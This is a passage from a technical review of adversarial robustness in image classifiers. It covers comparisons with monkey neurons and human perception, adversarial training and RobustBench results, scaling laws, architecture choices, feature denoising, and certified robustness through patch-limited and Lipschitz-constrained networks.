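sensitivity = [ maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ,

where r is the site's response and σ is its usual variation across unaltered pictures. They averaged this over many pictures and compared it with the same measure for units in the layer of a ResNet-50 just before its class scores.

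To find the perturbations, the researchers fitted a network to the recordings, attacked that network and showed the perturbed images to the monkey. They used the new responses to improve the fit, and repeated the cycle over six days. The monkey's sites were roughly ten times less sensitive than units in the ordinary ResNet-50 and slightly more sensitive than units in two adversarially trained networks. However, the attacks on the brain used only an approximate model, while those on the networks used exact gradients.

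The sites responded to perturbations of length 1, which is less than one brightness level per value. In a separate test, 50 people correctly judged whether two pictures differed by such a perturbation 51% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. One site barely responded to dogs, but a perturbation of length 2.5 made its response to a picture of a dog as strong as its response to its preferred category.

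Yet monkeys and people don't seem to misidentify objects after changes this small. Guo and colleagues suggest either that primate behaviour is less robust than it looks, or that a later stage of the brain, or the whole population of neurons in this one, corrects the errors. Averaging over many neurons might be enough to correct them. Suppose a decision depends on the average of 100 independent sites. If each site normally varies by σ, the average varies by only σ/10. Pushing one site by 5σ moves the average by 0.05σ, half its normal variation, while pushing all 100 sites by 0.5σ moves it by five times its normal variation. An attack on one neuron therefore reveals little about the decision, and an attacker who could target the decision directly might do much better.

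In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) used such perturbations to raise the activity of single neural sites in monkeys by 3.5 to 5.4 times their normal variation, while nearby sites changed little. This fits the idea that one neuron's activity can change while the rest of the population's stays almost the same. But they could also change the activity of groups of about ten sites in chosen combinations, by 2.7 times the normal variation on average, so the population does not simply cancel every disturbance. The effects were smaller than their model had predicted, and the experiment measured neural activity, not what the monkeys recognised.

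Their model also predicted that the perturbations that raise a chosen site's activity would depend on the picture, so no fixed pattern would work reliably across different pictures. If the brain behaves the same way, it may lack the universal directions that make ordinary networks easy to fool. The researchers did not test this on the monkeys.

### Nobody has measured a person's worst case

Nobody can compute gradients through a human visual system, so all the perturbations in these experiments came from a substitute for the brain. For both people and networks, measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound on the true value, but the bound is probably looser for people because the substitute is a rough copy.

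In the monkey recordings, the response to perturbations of length 1 grew 2.7-fold between the second and sixth days, as Guo and colleagues improved their substitute model. Had they stopped early, the neurons would have looked far more robust. They propose a similar procedure for behaviour, in which each round of human answers would improve the next round of attacks.

People withstand the perturbations that defeat ordinary networks, but that doesn't show they would withstand every change within the same size limit. This uncertainty weakens Borji's comparison between human vision and networks.

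### Is a robust network more like a person?

Robust networks can be used to design perturbations that work on people, which might suggest that adversarial training makes a network see as people do. McNeal and Ratan Murty (2025), in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard*, found some support for this in models that use a network's internal activity to predict human brain scans. Models built on ordinary and robust networks predicted responses to unaltered photographs about equally well. But perturbations too faint for people to notice drastically changed the predictions of models built on ordinary networks, and had much less effect on those built on robust ones. Perturbations designed with the robust models also carried over better to other models. However, the people scanned saw only unaltered photographs, so the study does not show how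 a human brain responds to perturbed ones.

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested the idea more directly, using pictures on which robust networks disagree. It used four adversarially trained ImageNet networks, two convolutional (ResNet-101 and ConvNeXt-L) and two transformers (ViT-B and Swin-L). All four were trained against ℓ∞ changes of 4 brightness levels, and their accuracy under AutoAttack ranged from 42% to 62%.

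For each pair of networks, f and g, and each pair of classes, A and B, the researchers searched for a picture x that minimised

−log f(A | x) − log g(B | x).

The total is small only if f is confident that the picture shows A while g is confident that it shows B. The candidates came from an image generator, so the results contained object-like forms instead of noise. An evolutionary search adjusted the generator's input without using the networks' gradients. This gave 1,008 pictures involving eight classes, including lion, race car and container ship. Sixty people each saw 168 pictures, with no time limit, and chose between the two classes for each one. Each picture was judged by ten people.

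| Predictor of a participant's choice | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Each of the four networks, on pictures designed to split it from another | 48.6–51.3% |
| The same four networks, on pictures designed to split two others | 64.6–72.0% |
| 17 further robust networks, on all the pictures | 60.7–73.2% |
| Majority of the other nine participants, on all the pictures | 85.9% |

The first row is weaker evidence against the networks than it looks, because the design fixed their average score at about 50%. Each picture compared two networks, and a participant's answer could agree with only one of them. But the design did not force all four networks to score so close to that average. When Reznik and colleagues simulated participants who shared one network's preferences, that network scored at least 85% on the pictures aimed at it. With the human participants, no network stood out in this way, even on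 pictures that all ten people had classified alike.

The 17 other networks provide better evidence of a general gap between networks and people, because they were not used to make the pictures. They agreed with individual participants 67.3% of the time on average, while participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. The networks agreed with one another only 67.2% of the time, so adversarial training had not made them classify these pictures the same way either.

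Reznik and colleagues also found no significant correlation between these networks' robustness, measured as accuracy under a 100-step PGD attack, and their agreement with people, although with 17 networks they could have missed a moderate one. On images perturbed to fool other networks, the two convolutional designs matched people's choices and confidence somewhat better than the two transformers did. The researchers do not attribute this to architecture, because the networks' training also differed.

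These results are consistent with the networks' robustness scores. Adversarial training constrains a network's outputs only within a small distance of the training photographs, and these generated pictures can lie far outside that range. Two networks can be equally stable near every photograph and still place the boundary between "lion" and "race car" quite differently farther away. A rise in robust accuracy is therefore poor evidence that a network has become more human-like, and supporting that claim requires tests on people.

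The study covers only networks trained against ℓ∞ changes of one size. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo mainly used networks trained with ℓ2 budgets and found that ℓ∞-trained ones were significantly worse at steering people towards a chosen category. ℓ2-trained networks might therefore agree with people more often on pictures like these.

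## How much robustness comes from training, and how much from ordinary design choices?

Robust accuracy is still the main measure of whether a network withstands faint perturbations, though it is a poor guide to whether the network resembles a person. On CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 8 brightness levels per colour value, the best robust accuracy on the main leaderboard is almost 74%, compared with 44% for the adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues. Most of that rise came with more training images, larger networks and better training methods. Researchers also redesigned the networks, but the new designs added less than one percentage point in the closest comparisons on CIFAR-10, which used the same training images.

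### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues framed it, pits an inner search for the most harmful perturbation against an outer search for weights that withstand it. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used a typical recipe for CIFAR-10. One training step goes as follows:

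1. Take a batch of 1,024 or 2,048 images and add a random change of up to 8 brightness levels to every value.
2. With the weights fixed, run ten steps of PGD, moving each value 2 levels at a time. Ten steps are enough to carry a value from one end of its allowed range to the other.
3. Hold the attacked images fixed and adjust the weights slightly to lower the loss, as in ordinary training.

The attack starts over with every batch, because a perturbation that worked before a weight update may not work after it. The extra gradients make each step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary training step.

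Bartoldson and colleagues also replaced the plain loss with one called TRADES, which takes the clean image into account:

L(θ, x, y) + β · D(p(x), p(x + δ)).

Here p is the network's list of output probabilities and D measures how much two such lists differ. The first term rewards a correct answer on the clean image, and the second penalises any change in the output under attack. A larger β generally increases robustness but lowers clean accuracy.

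### The CIFAR-10 leaderboard

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2021) is a public leaderboard that tests networks with AutoAttack and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. It excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, behave randomly, or run an optimisation every time they classify an image, because standard attacks often fail on these kinds of classifier even when the classifier is not robust. Croce and colleagues accept that the exclusions may bias the leaderboard, so it is a better record of conventional networks than of unusual ones.

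Most of the leading entries are WideResNets, residual networks with extra channels in each layer. A WideResNet-70-16 has 70 layers and 16 times the channels. The table follows the record through four papers: TRADES (2019), *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (2020), *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* by Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), and a paper by Bartoldson and colleagues. The figures come from RobustBench's April 2026 list.

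| Network | Extra training images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, WideResNet-28-10 | none | 94.78% | 0% |
| Mądry and colleagues, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| TRADES, WideResNet-34-10 | none | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, WideResNet-70-16 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| *Uncovering the Limits*, WideResNet-70-16 | photographs | 91.10% | 65.87% |
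| Wang, Pang and colleagues, WideResNet-70-16 | 50 million synthetic | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, WideResNet-94-16 | 300 million synthetic | 93.68% | 73.71% |

*Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026), a paper from June, still lists Bartoldson and colleagues' network as the leader.

The two rows for *Uncovering the Limits* show the value of data most clearly. Both use the same architecture, and extra photographs raised robust accuracy by almost 9 points and clean accuracy by almost 6. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and a network can learn to resist attacks on those images without resisting attacks on new ones. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues saw the same problem in the gradients, which shrank on training images but grew on test images.

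Synthetic images help in the same way. A diffusion model, which turns noise into a picture by removing the noise in small steps, can generate as many new training images as the computing budget allows. Wang, Pang and colleagues used a newer diffusion model than earlier work had, and raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 4.58 points over the previous best comparable result without using photographs from outside that dataset. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, they gained 8.03 points, but robust accuracy still reached only 42.67%. That network was still first on RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list in April 2026.

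Two papers from 2021, *Fixing Data Augmentation to Improve Adversarial Robustness* and *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained networks of several sizes on synthetic images. RobustBench gives these robust accuracies:

| Network | 1 million synthetic images | 100 million synthetic images |
|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 56.66% | 58.50% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 60.73% | 63.38% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.20% | 66.10% |

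The left-hand column comes from the first paper and the right-hand column from the second, so the difference between columns may also reflect other changes in training. Within each column, the largest network scores about 7.5 points higher than the smallest. Adding still more layers helped little. With 1 million images, a WideResNet with 106 layers reached 64.58%, only 0.38 points more than one of the same width with 70 layers.

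Diffusion models may be useful for more than generating training images. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) also trains the classifier to align its internal representations with a diffusion model's, and reports consistent improvements across datasets.

### Scaling laws and a ceiling near 90%

Bartoldson and colleagues wanted to know whether more computing power would finish the job. They trained WideResNets with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million synthetic images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula for the loss under attack:

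L = A/N^α + B′/D^β + E′,

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of training images. (This β is a fitted exponent, unrelated to the one in TRADES.) The first term shrinks as the network grows, and the second shrinks as the data grow. E′ is the loss that would remain with an infinitely large network and infinitely many images. B′ and E′ both depend on the quality of the images, measured by how closely their statistics match those of real photographs.

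According to the formula, network size and data should grow at about the same rate when the synthetic images are good, so earlier record-holders were too large for the amount of data they used. Bartoldson and colleagues used about as much computing power as Wang, Pang and colleagues, but trained a smaller network on more images. Their WideResNet-82-8 had 79 million parameters instead of 267 million and reached 71.59%, 0.9 points more than the larger network. They also calculated that a network half the optimal size needs only about 10% more computation to train, and it then takes less computation to use.

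The formula also predicts that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, even with perfect synthetic data. The researchers estimate that humans perform at about the same level. Matching human performance would take roughly 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, nearly a billion times what their best network required. That would take 25,000 high-end processors about 3,000 years. The researchers conclude that progress will have to come from more efficient training and better architectures.

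That conclusion doesn't show that a better architecture exists. Its numbers also depend on extending a curve nine orders of magnitude beyond the data. The formula includes a constant that always makes the curve level off, and the fit determines only the height of that ceiling. All the networks were WideResNets trained in much the same way, so a different method could have a different curve.

To see whether the ceiling might be real, Bartoldson and colleagues looked at the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000 in the test set, that their best network got wrong. Three members of the research team and GPT-4, an OpenAI model that accepts images, each classified all of them. The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. If they would also have been right on the 7,371 images that the network classified correctly, their accuracy on the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%, close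 to the predicted ceiling. Under the same assumption, GPT-4's accuracy would be 85.31%.

Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because the original object was no longer recognisable enough. When they left these out, their network's robust accuracy rose to 79.49%. In 39% of the invalid images, the attack had created what looked like an object of another class, and most of the people made the same mistake as the network. A perturbation of 8 brightness levels can do this to a picture only 32 pixels wide, especially when the attacker designs it with a robust network. Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo found that using a robust network had the same effect with larger photographs.

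If they are right, 100% is the wrong target for this test, and the best network is about 17 points below people instead of 26. But three members of one team are a very small sample, and they misidentified more than a tenth of the same pictures even before the attack. The perturbations were also designed to fool the network, so the test measures how often they happen to hide the object from a person too. Perturbations designed to fool people might do more harm.

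### The cost in ordinary accuracy

*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compares the clean accuracy of 186 adversarially trained networks from RobustBench with that of ordinarily trained networks. It compares each one with the best ordinarily trained network on record, whatever its architecture, and with one that has the same architecture, or a similar one where Bunzel could find no exact match. The gaps in accuracy below are averages, in percentage points.

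| Test | Clean accuracy of robust networks | Gap to the best ordinary network | Gap to a matched architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 91.8% | 7.7 | 3.5 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ budget 8 levels | 87.5% | 12.0 | 7.6 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞ budget 8 levels | 66.6% | 29.5 | 17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ budget 4 levels | 73.1% | 17.9 | 8.5 |

The matched comparison is the fairer measure of how much adversarial training reduces accuracy, although about half of the matches are only approximate. It may still understate the reduction, because many of the robust networks were trained on millions of synthetic images, and on ImageNet Bunzel deliberately took the ordinary networks' accuracy from their original training recipes rather than later, better ones.

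As training has improved, robust networks have lost less accuracy on clean images. Bartoldson and colleagues' network beats Mądry and colleagues' by 6.5 points on clean images and by 30 points under attack, which is inconsistent with a fixed tradeoff in which every gain in robustness lowers accuracy. The result fits the superposition account's prediction that larger networks can recover lost accuracy, but the extra data could have had the same effect. The ten most robust networks for CIFAR-100 are still 21 points less accurate on clean images than the best ordinary one, so some of the loss may be permanent on harder tasks.

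### Perturbations outside the budget

Adversarial training protects mainly against the kind of change used in training. With an ℓ∞ budget of 8 brightness levels, training never includes a CIFAR-10 image with one value changed by 100 levels. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 allows that change, because one value can move by up to 128 levels if the rest stay the same. *Auto-ART* (2026) tests ten CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench under ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ1 budgets (the ℓ1 norm is the sum of the sizes of all the changes) and argues that a score under one norm can hide worst-case failures under another.

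Rotations and colour shifts also fall outside a small ℓp budget, so Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓp perturbations as necessary but not sufficient. Yin and colleagues found that adversarial training can even make a network worse at handling fog and reduced contrast.

Larger-scale training also seems to help against attacks that use norms absent from training. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) adversarially trained a billion-parameter vision transformer on more than a billion captioned web images. On ImageNet, it reached a robust accuracy of 71.0% at an ℓ∞ budget of 4 brightness levels, 11.4 points above the previous record. The average for the 30 ImageNet networks in Bunzel's comparison is 46.7%. The network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it also beat earlier ℓ∞-trained networks by about 14 points under ℓ2 attacks and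 13 under ℓ1 attacks.

The transformer was a standard one. To keep the computation manageable, the researchers did most of the training with single-step attacks on images reduced from 224 to 112 pixels a side, then finished with a much shorter stage of three-step attacks on full-size images. In a trial with a smaller transformer, the reduced images cut the computation by three-quarters, while robust accuracy under PGD dropped from 54.5% to 52.5%. Without the final stage, robust accuracy was only 39.3%. To learn from web images without class labels, the network matched each attacked image to its caption, using a pretrained CLIP-style text encoder.

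### Redesigned residual networks

In 2023, two groups each trained a large residual network with 50 million synthetic CIFAR-10 images. Peng and colleagues, in *Robust Principles*, used a redesigned WideResNet-70-16, and Wang, Pang and colleagues used the ordinary one. On RobustBench, the redesigned network has a robust accuracy of 71.07% and the ordinary one 70.69%, a difference of 38 of the 10,000 test images. This gap could be chance, because when another group trained two smaller CIFAR-10 networks ten times each with different random seeds, robust accuracy varied by 0.7 to 0.9 points around its average.

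Other studies have examined depth, width and activation functions one at a time. *Exploring Architectural Ingredients of Adversarially Robust Deep Neural Networks* (2021) varied the depth and width of each stage of a WideResNet. Its results suggest that making the last stage narrower and shallower can improve robustness, according to a summary in *NERO-Net* (Valentim, Antunes and Lourenço, 2026). This is an exception to the rule that larger networks are more robust, since it matters where the extra capacity goes.

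Smooth activation functions, which bend gradually where the ReLU has a sharp corner, are another common choice. Bartoldson and colleagues used one called SiLU in all their networks. It is hard to tell how much they contribute to robustness. *Parameterizing Activation Functions for Adversarial Robustness* (2021) trained a WideResNet-28-10 that learned the shape of its activation function, using about 6 million synthetic images. The network scored 61.55% on RobustBench. The same design reached 60.73% with 1 million images and 63.38% with 100 million, so the extra data could account for the score. Valentim and colleagues also cite work arguing that the benefit of an activation function depends on training settings such as weight decay.

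Changes to a network's first layers, or stem, may matter more for attacks the network wasn't trained against. Singh, Croce and Hein replaced the vision transformer's usual single-step conversion of patches with a convolutional stem, which applies several layers of small filters. They found that this made ImageNet networks trained against ℓ∞ attacks more robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. The result fits the evidence from universal patterns that some of the sensitivity begins in the early layers.

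Some additions to a trained network improve robustness until an attack is adapted to them. MeanSparse, a 2024 method, inserts an operation that suppresses small variations in a layer's activations. When its designers added it to Bartoldson and colleagues' network, robust accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 73.71% to 75.28%. But the operation interferes with gradients, and an attack that used a smoother substitute when computing them reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network's.

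Similarly, a WideResNet-70-16 whose final block computes its output by solving a differential equation scored 71.28% under AutoAttack, but only 64.20% once the tests included perturbations made for the network it was built from. That original network scores 66.56%. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) reports that a new activation module improves a ResNet-18 by up to 4.99 points on one combined measure. Given the earlier results, this gain needs independent testing before anyone credits it to the design.

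### Transformers and convolutional networks

Transformers differ from residual networks more than any of these variants do. At first, they looked like a poor choice for robust networks on small images. On RobustBench's CIFAR-10 list, the best transformer from the 2022 paper *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* has a robust accuracy of 57.58%. WideResNets had already passed 65% by then. On ImageNet, transformers seemed the better choice, since they filled most of the top places.

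Wu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, traced much of the transformer architecture's apparent weakness to a shortage of training images. Transformers tend to overfit small training sets. When a transformer called ViT-B/2 was adversarially trained on CIFAR-10's own images alone, it reached 56.85% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With nine synthetic images for every real one, it reached 73.77%, and its accuracy on clean images rose from 77% to 94%.

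They then compared the transformer with the WideResNet-70-16 of Wang, Pang and colleagues, training both on the same synthetic images for 2,000 passes through a training set the size of CIFAR-10. Under AutoAttack, the transformer classified 71.31% of images correctly and the WideResNet 70.69%. The transformer had a third as many parameters.

The two models were trained similarly, but Wu and colleagues set the TRADES β to 3 for the transformer because that gave the best result, whereas the WideResNet had used 5. With β at 5 and the WideResNet's level of label smoothing (training towards slightly less than full confidence in the right answer), the transformer scored 71.07%. They also used a different optimiser because the transformer learned badly with the usual one. This probably does not explain the transformer's lead, since the new optimiser only raised a smaller WideResNet's score from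 67.31% to 67.42%. But the lead is only 0.4 to 0.6 points, which could come from tuning or chance.

Wu and colleagues' best figure is much higher, at 74.97%, from a larger transformer, ViT-L/2, trained for 10,000 passes. That is above the leader on RobustBench, whose April 2026 list does not include it. The transformer had five times as much training as the WideResNet-70-16. Bartoldson and colleagues' WideResNet-94-16 is a closer match, since it also trained on about 500 million images, counting repeats. The transformer scored 1.26 points higher than that model, with different synthetic data and training settings. The two designs seem nearly equal on CIFAR-10 once both have enough images.

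The transformers' lead on ImageNet is also weak evidence for their design. Large robust transformers have often had more parameters and more data than the networks they overtook, as in the billion-image experiment. Modern convolutional networks have also done well on ImageNet. Singh and colleagues developed a training scheme that works with both vision transformers and ConvNeXt, a convolutional design. In Bunzel's comparison, one of their ConvNeXt networks came closer to the typical accuracy of ordinary networks than any other robust ImageNet network did.

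### Feature denoising

In *Feature Denoising for Improving Adversarial Robustness*, Xie, Wu and colleagues added a component to the network specifically to counter perturbations. They had noticed that a perturbation too faint to see in the image causes strong activity inside the network, including where the image contains nothing relevant. They tried to remove this noise from a layer's feature map, the grid of vectors the layer produces, one for each position in the image.

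Their best filter is called non-local means. The name has nothing to do with non-local perturbations. It means that the filter averages over all positions, including distant ones, instead of only over neighbours. The new vector at position i is

yᵢ = (1/C) Σⱼ f(xᵢ, xⱼ) xⱼ,

where f gives more weight to positions with similar vectors and C scales the weights. A small trainable layer then adjusts the result, and the network adds it to the original feature map, so that useful detail can survive the averaging.

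Xie and colleagues put four such blocks in a ResNet-152 and adversarially trained it on ImageNet. The attacks had a budget of 16 brightness levels and tried to make the network choose a particular wrong class, picked at random. The table shows accuracy after PGD attacks of increasing length:

| PGD steps | ResNet-152 | With denoising blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52.5% | 55.7% |
| 100 | 41.7% | 45.5% |
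| 2,000 | 39.2% | 42.6% |

The gain of 3 to 4 points hardly changes as the attack gets longer, and the attacker could compute gradients through the blocks. This suggests that the blocks do more than hide gradients, although the tests predate AutoAttack. The attacker also had to force one random wrong class, which is harder than causing any mistake, so these figures are not comparable with RobustBench's.

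The extra parameters in the denoising blocks do not explain the gain. When Xie and colleagues removed the filter and kept only the small trainable layer, the network did worse than with any filter. Even simple averaging over neighbouring positions helped in these tests. But against five older attack programs that had no access to the network, local filters did no better than blocks without a filter (about 44% accuracy), while non-local averaging reached 46.4%. With a denoising block after every residual block, accuracy rose to 49.5%. A network of this kind won the defence track of a 2018 competition with 50.6% accuracy against 48 unknown attackers, while the runner-up scored 40.8%.

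All of these defences relied on adversarial training, which took about 52 hours on 128 processors for the plain ResNet-152. The blocks raised the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks from 62.3% to 65.3%, still below the 78.9% that ordinary training gives. Without adversarial training, they changed clean accuracy by at most about 0.2 points. Xie and colleagues hoped that others would design networks with "innate" robustness, but did not claim to have designed one.

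Non-local averaging would probably not be enough by itself, because one version of the filter is mathematically the same as the self-attention in a transformer, and ordinary transformers are easy to fool. Averaging cancels random noise well, but an attacker can align the changes so that they don't cancel, as with a linear score.

### Searching for robustness without adversarial training

Almost all of these comparisons use adversarially trained networks, so they might miss an architecture that is robust after ordinary training. Valentim and colleagues looked for one with NERO-Net, a program that imitates evolution. It starts with a known convolutional network and randomly changes its layers, connections and training settings. It trains each variant in the ordinary way for 10 to 30 minutes, keeps the best and repeats. They ran the search five times, testing 400 candidates each time.

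The program scores each candidate by

F = (1 + β²) · C · A / (C + β²A),

where C is its clean accuracy and A is the share of its correct answers that survive a single-step FGSM attack with a budget of 8 levels. They set β to 4, which puts most of the weight on clean accuracy. They used FGSM even though it is a weak attack, because a stronger one would reduce every candidate's score to nearly zero and leave the search with nothing to select.

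Valentim and colleagues then trained the winning network and the original one for longer, ten times each. The table gives accuracy on clean images and the share of correct answers that survived each attack:

| Training and attack | Original network | Evolved network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training, clean images | 95.55% | 93.47% |
| Ordinary training, FGSM | 39.73% | 47.88% |
| Ordinary training, 20-step PGD | 0% | 0.13% |
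| Adversarial training, AutoAttack, ℓ∞ budget of 8 levels | 47.13% | 40.40% |
| Adversarial training, APGD attacks, ℓ2 budget 0.5 | 60.79% | 70.98% |

The search found a network that resists FGSM, the attack used to select it, but PGD defeats that network almost completely. Selecting for resistance to FGSM may simply have favoured a sharply curved loss, which makes single-step attacks less effective. Valentim and colleagues agree that calling the evolved network robust would be misleading.

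After adversarial training, the evolved network is less robust than the original to ℓ∞ attacks. It correctly classifies 33.96% of all test images under attack, compared with about 40% for the original. Valentim and colleagues note that the evolved network is eight times as large and may need different training settings, which they have not yet tested. Under ℓ2 attacks, however, the evolved network has a 10-point advantage. Both networks had the same training, so the design apparently affects how well protection against one kind of perturbation carries over to another.

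## Can an architecture guarantee that its answer will not change?

A robust accuracy measured with AutoAttack holds only until someone finds a stronger attack, as happened with MeanSparse. Some designs instead allow a proof that no perturbation within the budget changes the network's answer for a given image. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and with such a proof. *LiST* (2026) points out that the true robust accuracy lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy measured under attack.

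A program can try to prove that an ordinary network's answer will not change by translating the network into a set of constraints and searching for a counterexample. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) explains that the exact problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, so the search takes too long for networks of useful size. Designers therefore try to build networks for which the proof is easy.

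### Patches and small receptive fields

A guarantee is simplest to prove when the attacker can change only one part of the picture. *PatchGuard* (2020) attributes the success of adversarial patches to large receptive fields, which let a patch disturb many of a network's internal features, and to insecure ways of combining those features. Its defence uses small receptive fields and then masks the features that appear corrupted.

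Suppose a network computes one cell of features from each window of a photograph 224 pixels wide, and that the windows are 17 pixels wide and 8 pixels apart. This gives a grid of 26 by 26 cells, or 676 in all. In each direction, a patch p pixels wide can touch at most

(p + r − 1) / s

windows, rounded up, where r is the width of a window and s the spacing. For a patch 32 pixels wide this is (32 + 17 − 1)/8 = 6, so the patch reaches at most 36 cells, about 5% of the grid.

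If each cell casts one vote for a class, a patch can at worst switch all 36 cells it affects from the winning class to the runner-up, which cuts the winner's lead by 72 votes. When the lead is larger than that, no patch of this size can change the answer, whatever its content or position. Averaging the cells' scores gives no such guarantee, because one corrupted cell could produce a score large enough to outweigh all the others. PatchGuard therefore masks suspicious cells before adding up the scores.

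A faint change across the whole picture reaches all 676 cells. By the same reasoning, the lead could then shrink by as much as 1,352 votes, which is more than any class can lead by, so the proof cannot guarantee the answer. The proof depends only on how many cells an attacker can reach, not on how much each one changes, so the guarantee is no stronger when the perturbation is tiny.

### Attacks through context

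Large receptive fields create another weakness in semantic segmentation, where a network labels every pixel as road, car, person and so on. *Indirect Local Attacks for Context-aware Semantic Segmentation Networks* (2019) describes attacks that alter only parts of the image outside the target object. In one example, imperceptible noise in a few boxes elsewhere in the image made a network mislabel moving objects such as vehicles. The same kind of attack barely affected an older, fully convolutional network.

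The more accurate segmentation networks were also more sensitive to perturbations, probably because they use more of the surrounding scene to label each pixel. This improves their answers but gives distant pixels more influence. Restricting that influence would reduce accuracy somewhat, and it would not stop a perturbation that covers the whole image, because such a perturbation also changes the pixels inside each object.

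### Limiting how much a change can grow

When a perturbation reaches every part of a network, the architecture has to limit how much the perturbation can grow as it passes through. This limit is the network's Lipschitz constant, L. The vector of class scores can change by at most L times the size of the perturbation, with both measured in Euclidean distance.

The constants of successive layers multiply. If one layer can double the length of a change and the next can triple it, the two together can make it six times as long. Twenty layers that can each lengthen a change by a factor of 1.5 can together lengthen it by a factor of more than 3,000. Szegedy and colleagues calculated such products in 2013 and found them very large. The product usually overestimates how much the whole network can lengthen a change, because the direction one layer stretches most may not be the direction the next stretches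 most. Finding the exact constant of a trained network is another computationally hard problem, so most designers keep every layer's constant at 1, which keeps the product at 1.

For a layer of weighted sums, the constant is the largest singular value of the weight matrix, the most it can stretch any input. Dividing the matrix by that value brings the constant down to 1, but it also shrinks the signal in most other directions, and the losses accumulate over many layers. An orthogonal matrix avoids this because it rotates or reflects its input without changing the length. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, construct one from

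W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix and V is any matrix with independent columns. W reverses the part of the input that lies along V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), for example, W turns (3, 4) into (−4, −3), and both have length 5. Training can change V freely, because W remains orthogonal. In a convolutional layer, Lai and colleagues take the Fourier transform and apply the formula separately at each frequency.

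The activation functions also have to preserve length. A ReLU has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but it turns (5, −2) into (5, 0), losing part of the signal. A sorting activation puts the larger value of each pair first, so it turns (−2, 5) into (5, −2) and changes only the positions of the values. For the pair (x, −x), its first output is the absolute value of x. Brau and colleagues note that a plain stack of ReLU layers with the same limits on its weights cannot compute the absolute value without shrinking the gradient.

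The sensitivity of self-attention is harder to limit. Self-attention multiplies quantities computed from the input by one another, so its sensitivity grows without limit as the input values grow. Researchers have built substitutes with bounded sensitivity, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) also removes convolution. It proves that a filter applied to one channel, with the picture's edges wrapped around, preserves every length only if it has a single non-zero weight, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the picture and may reverse its sign. The network therefore shifts some channels by one position up, down, left or right, and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices. Over many layers, this lets distant parts of the picture interact. Without the shifts, accuracy on CIFAR-10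 dropped from 85.0% to 62.2%. Earlier methods convert ordinary weights into orthogonal ones at every training step, but *LipNeXt* updates the orthogonal matrices directly. This takes so little compute that the researchers could train a network with two billion parameters, whereas most earlier Lipschitz networks had at most 32 million.

### From margin to certified radius

Once L is known, the certificate takes one run of the network. Let M be the margin, the gap between the highest score and the second highest. The answer cannot change under any perturbation with a Euclidean length below

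M / (√2 · L).

The √2 appears because the smallest change that closes a gap of M between the top score and another lowers the top score by M/2 and raises the other by M/2. Together, these changes move the list of scores a distance of M/√2.

With L = 1 and a margin of 0.2, the certified radius is 0.141, or about 36/255, a standard test radius for these networks. This is a much weaker requirement than the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255 in most attack tests, although 36/255 is the larger number, because a change of 8/255 at every value of a CIFAR-10 image has a Euclidean length of 1.74, about twelve times the certified radius. The certificate covers a change of 36 brightness levels to one value, or of about 0.65 levels to all 3,072 values.

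A large margin guarantees little robustness unless L is also small. Brau and colleagues compared an ordinary ResNet-56 with a Lipschitz network on one CIFAR-10 image. The ResNet had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length 0.07 reduced it to zero. The Lipschitz network's margin guaranteed that no perturbation shorter than 0.24 could change its answer.

The training loss has to encourage large margins, because a network with L = 1 can give correct answers with margins close to zero. One common loss penalises every image whose margin is too small for the desired radius. Lai and colleagues' loss also reduces the weight of images that already have a large margin, so that the rest have more influence on training.

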